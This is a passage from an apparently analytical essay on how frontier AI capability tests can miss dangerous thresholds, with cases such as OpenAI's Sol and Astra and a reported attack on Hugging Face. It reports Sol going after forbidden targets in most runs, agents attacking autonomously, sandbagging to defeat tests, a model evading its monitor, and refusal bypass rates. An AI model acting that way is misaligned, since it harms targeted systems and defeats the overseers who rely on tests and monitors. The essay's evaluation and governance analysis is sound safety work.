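The last column shows what happens if evaluators have few tests for the more severe dangers, perhaps because they cannot afford them. The weaker set of tests misses the crossing 40% of the time, but its average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 periods because the average includes only detected crossings. An agency that judged its testing by how quickly it caught known crossings could therefore think its testing had improved.

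Lowering the threshold makes a miss less likely because more of the existing tests lie above it. Raising it beyond the point where tests become sparse increases the chance of a miss to over 80%. But evaluators who test only for severe dangers get no warning as systems approach the threshold, and governments may need that time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. This supports the case for keeping warning levels like the ones OpenAI dropped, though a company can track progress below a threshold without naming a level for it.

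They also suggest how a cautious government could respond. If systems look far from a threshold and progress is steady, it could fund new tests near the threshold and publish in advance the results it would expect if current estimates were too low. If earlier systems proved more dangerous than their first tests indicated, and new ones are close to the threshold, it could require developers to scale up in smaller steps.

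The model leaves out false alarms, so extra testing in it never leads anyone to restrict a harmless system, and the cost C from the earlier calculation does not arise. The model covers only the lower bound, and Bova and colleagues leave upper bounds to later work. Its single scale also cannot represent a system that is dangerous because it combines several moderate skills. Bova and colleagues did not estimate the sensitivity of any real test suite, so the model's delays can't be converted into weeks. They mention that deliberate underperformance would reduce sensitivity at higher levels. If a system concealed everything above the threshold, sensitivity there would be zero and the tests would never detect that the system had crossed it.

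### Capabilities that came to light after release

GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest documented case of an elicitation gap in a released model. It had been available for months when Project Naptime's scaffold showed how well it could exploit buffer overflows.

Earlier tests probably missed some of GPT-5.5's hacking ability because of a gap in what they covered. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with a new benchmark for finding unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol found several serious flaws, but GPT-5.5, which was already public, also found the most severe ones. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.5 as High, so the discovery did not change that model's classification.

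The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. On 9 July, only days before the attack, OpenAI published its assessment that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol was involved, that an unreleased model also played a key role, and that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened. Nobody can infer from this what Sol could have done alone, and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target in OpenAI's sense.

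The earlier tests may have missed mainly a propensity. OpenAI later gave Sol very hard tasks alongside tempting but forbidden targets, with its usual safeguards off. Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs. If the earlier tests also missed a capability, the most likely explanation is a coverage gap, because testing attacks on assigned software does not show what agents can do outside the assignment.

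The agents reportedly worked independently for days, which is relevant to the earlier dispute about long-range autonomy. But they used newer models, so the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability in February. None of these cases shows a model deliberately hiding a skill before release, but such a case would also be the hardest to document.

### Inability arguments or evidence about safeguards

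Some argue that developers should show that their safeguards work instead of trying to show what a model cannot do. For the leading models, developers have little choice in some fields. Nobody can argue that a model is unable to hack if it has broken out of a hardened browser, and OpenAI justified Astra's release by its safeguards. Evidence about safeguards can also stay valid longer than a capability bound, which may no longer hold once someone invents a better scaffold. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a policy OpenAI published in November 2026, the company now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases.

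Tests of safeguards have similar gaps to tests of capability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other layers, such as automated filters and account bans, should make this much harder in practice, but testers can miss an attack that someone else later invents, just as they can miss a scaffold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version for not specifying how much assurance safeguards must provide.

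Developers also need capability bounds to decide how strong their safeguards must be. A filter that fails once in a thousand attempts may be adequate for a model that gives a novice modest help, but inadequate for one that can attack critical systems by itself. OpenAI's decisions about Sol and Astra depended on this distinction.

Safeguards against the model itself also rely on an inability argument. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions to stop unauthorised behaviour, which works only if Astra cannot evade the monitor. Astra's control over its own reasoning makes that hard to assume, so evaluators need a tight bound on its ability to evade monitoring, even though OpenAI has conceded that Astra can hack.

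For less capable models, inability remains a reasonable basis for release. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes comparing a new model with an earlier one the developer already considered safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may need no further tests. If the earlier model was safe only because of its safeguards, the new one needs the same safeguards. Any mistake in assessing the earlier model also carries over to the new one. OpenAI used a similar comparison when it applied Sol's result to two smaller models, Terra and Luna.

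For the leading models, it is better to base release on safeguards and use a cautious capability bound to decide how strong those safeguards must be. A developer unsure whether a model is High in OpenAI's framework can treat it as High, which adds a moderate burden. But Critical is the highest level, so if OpenAI cannot tell how far past Critical a model is, it has no stricter level to apply. It must then either trust its safeguards against an attacker of unknown skill or withhold the model.
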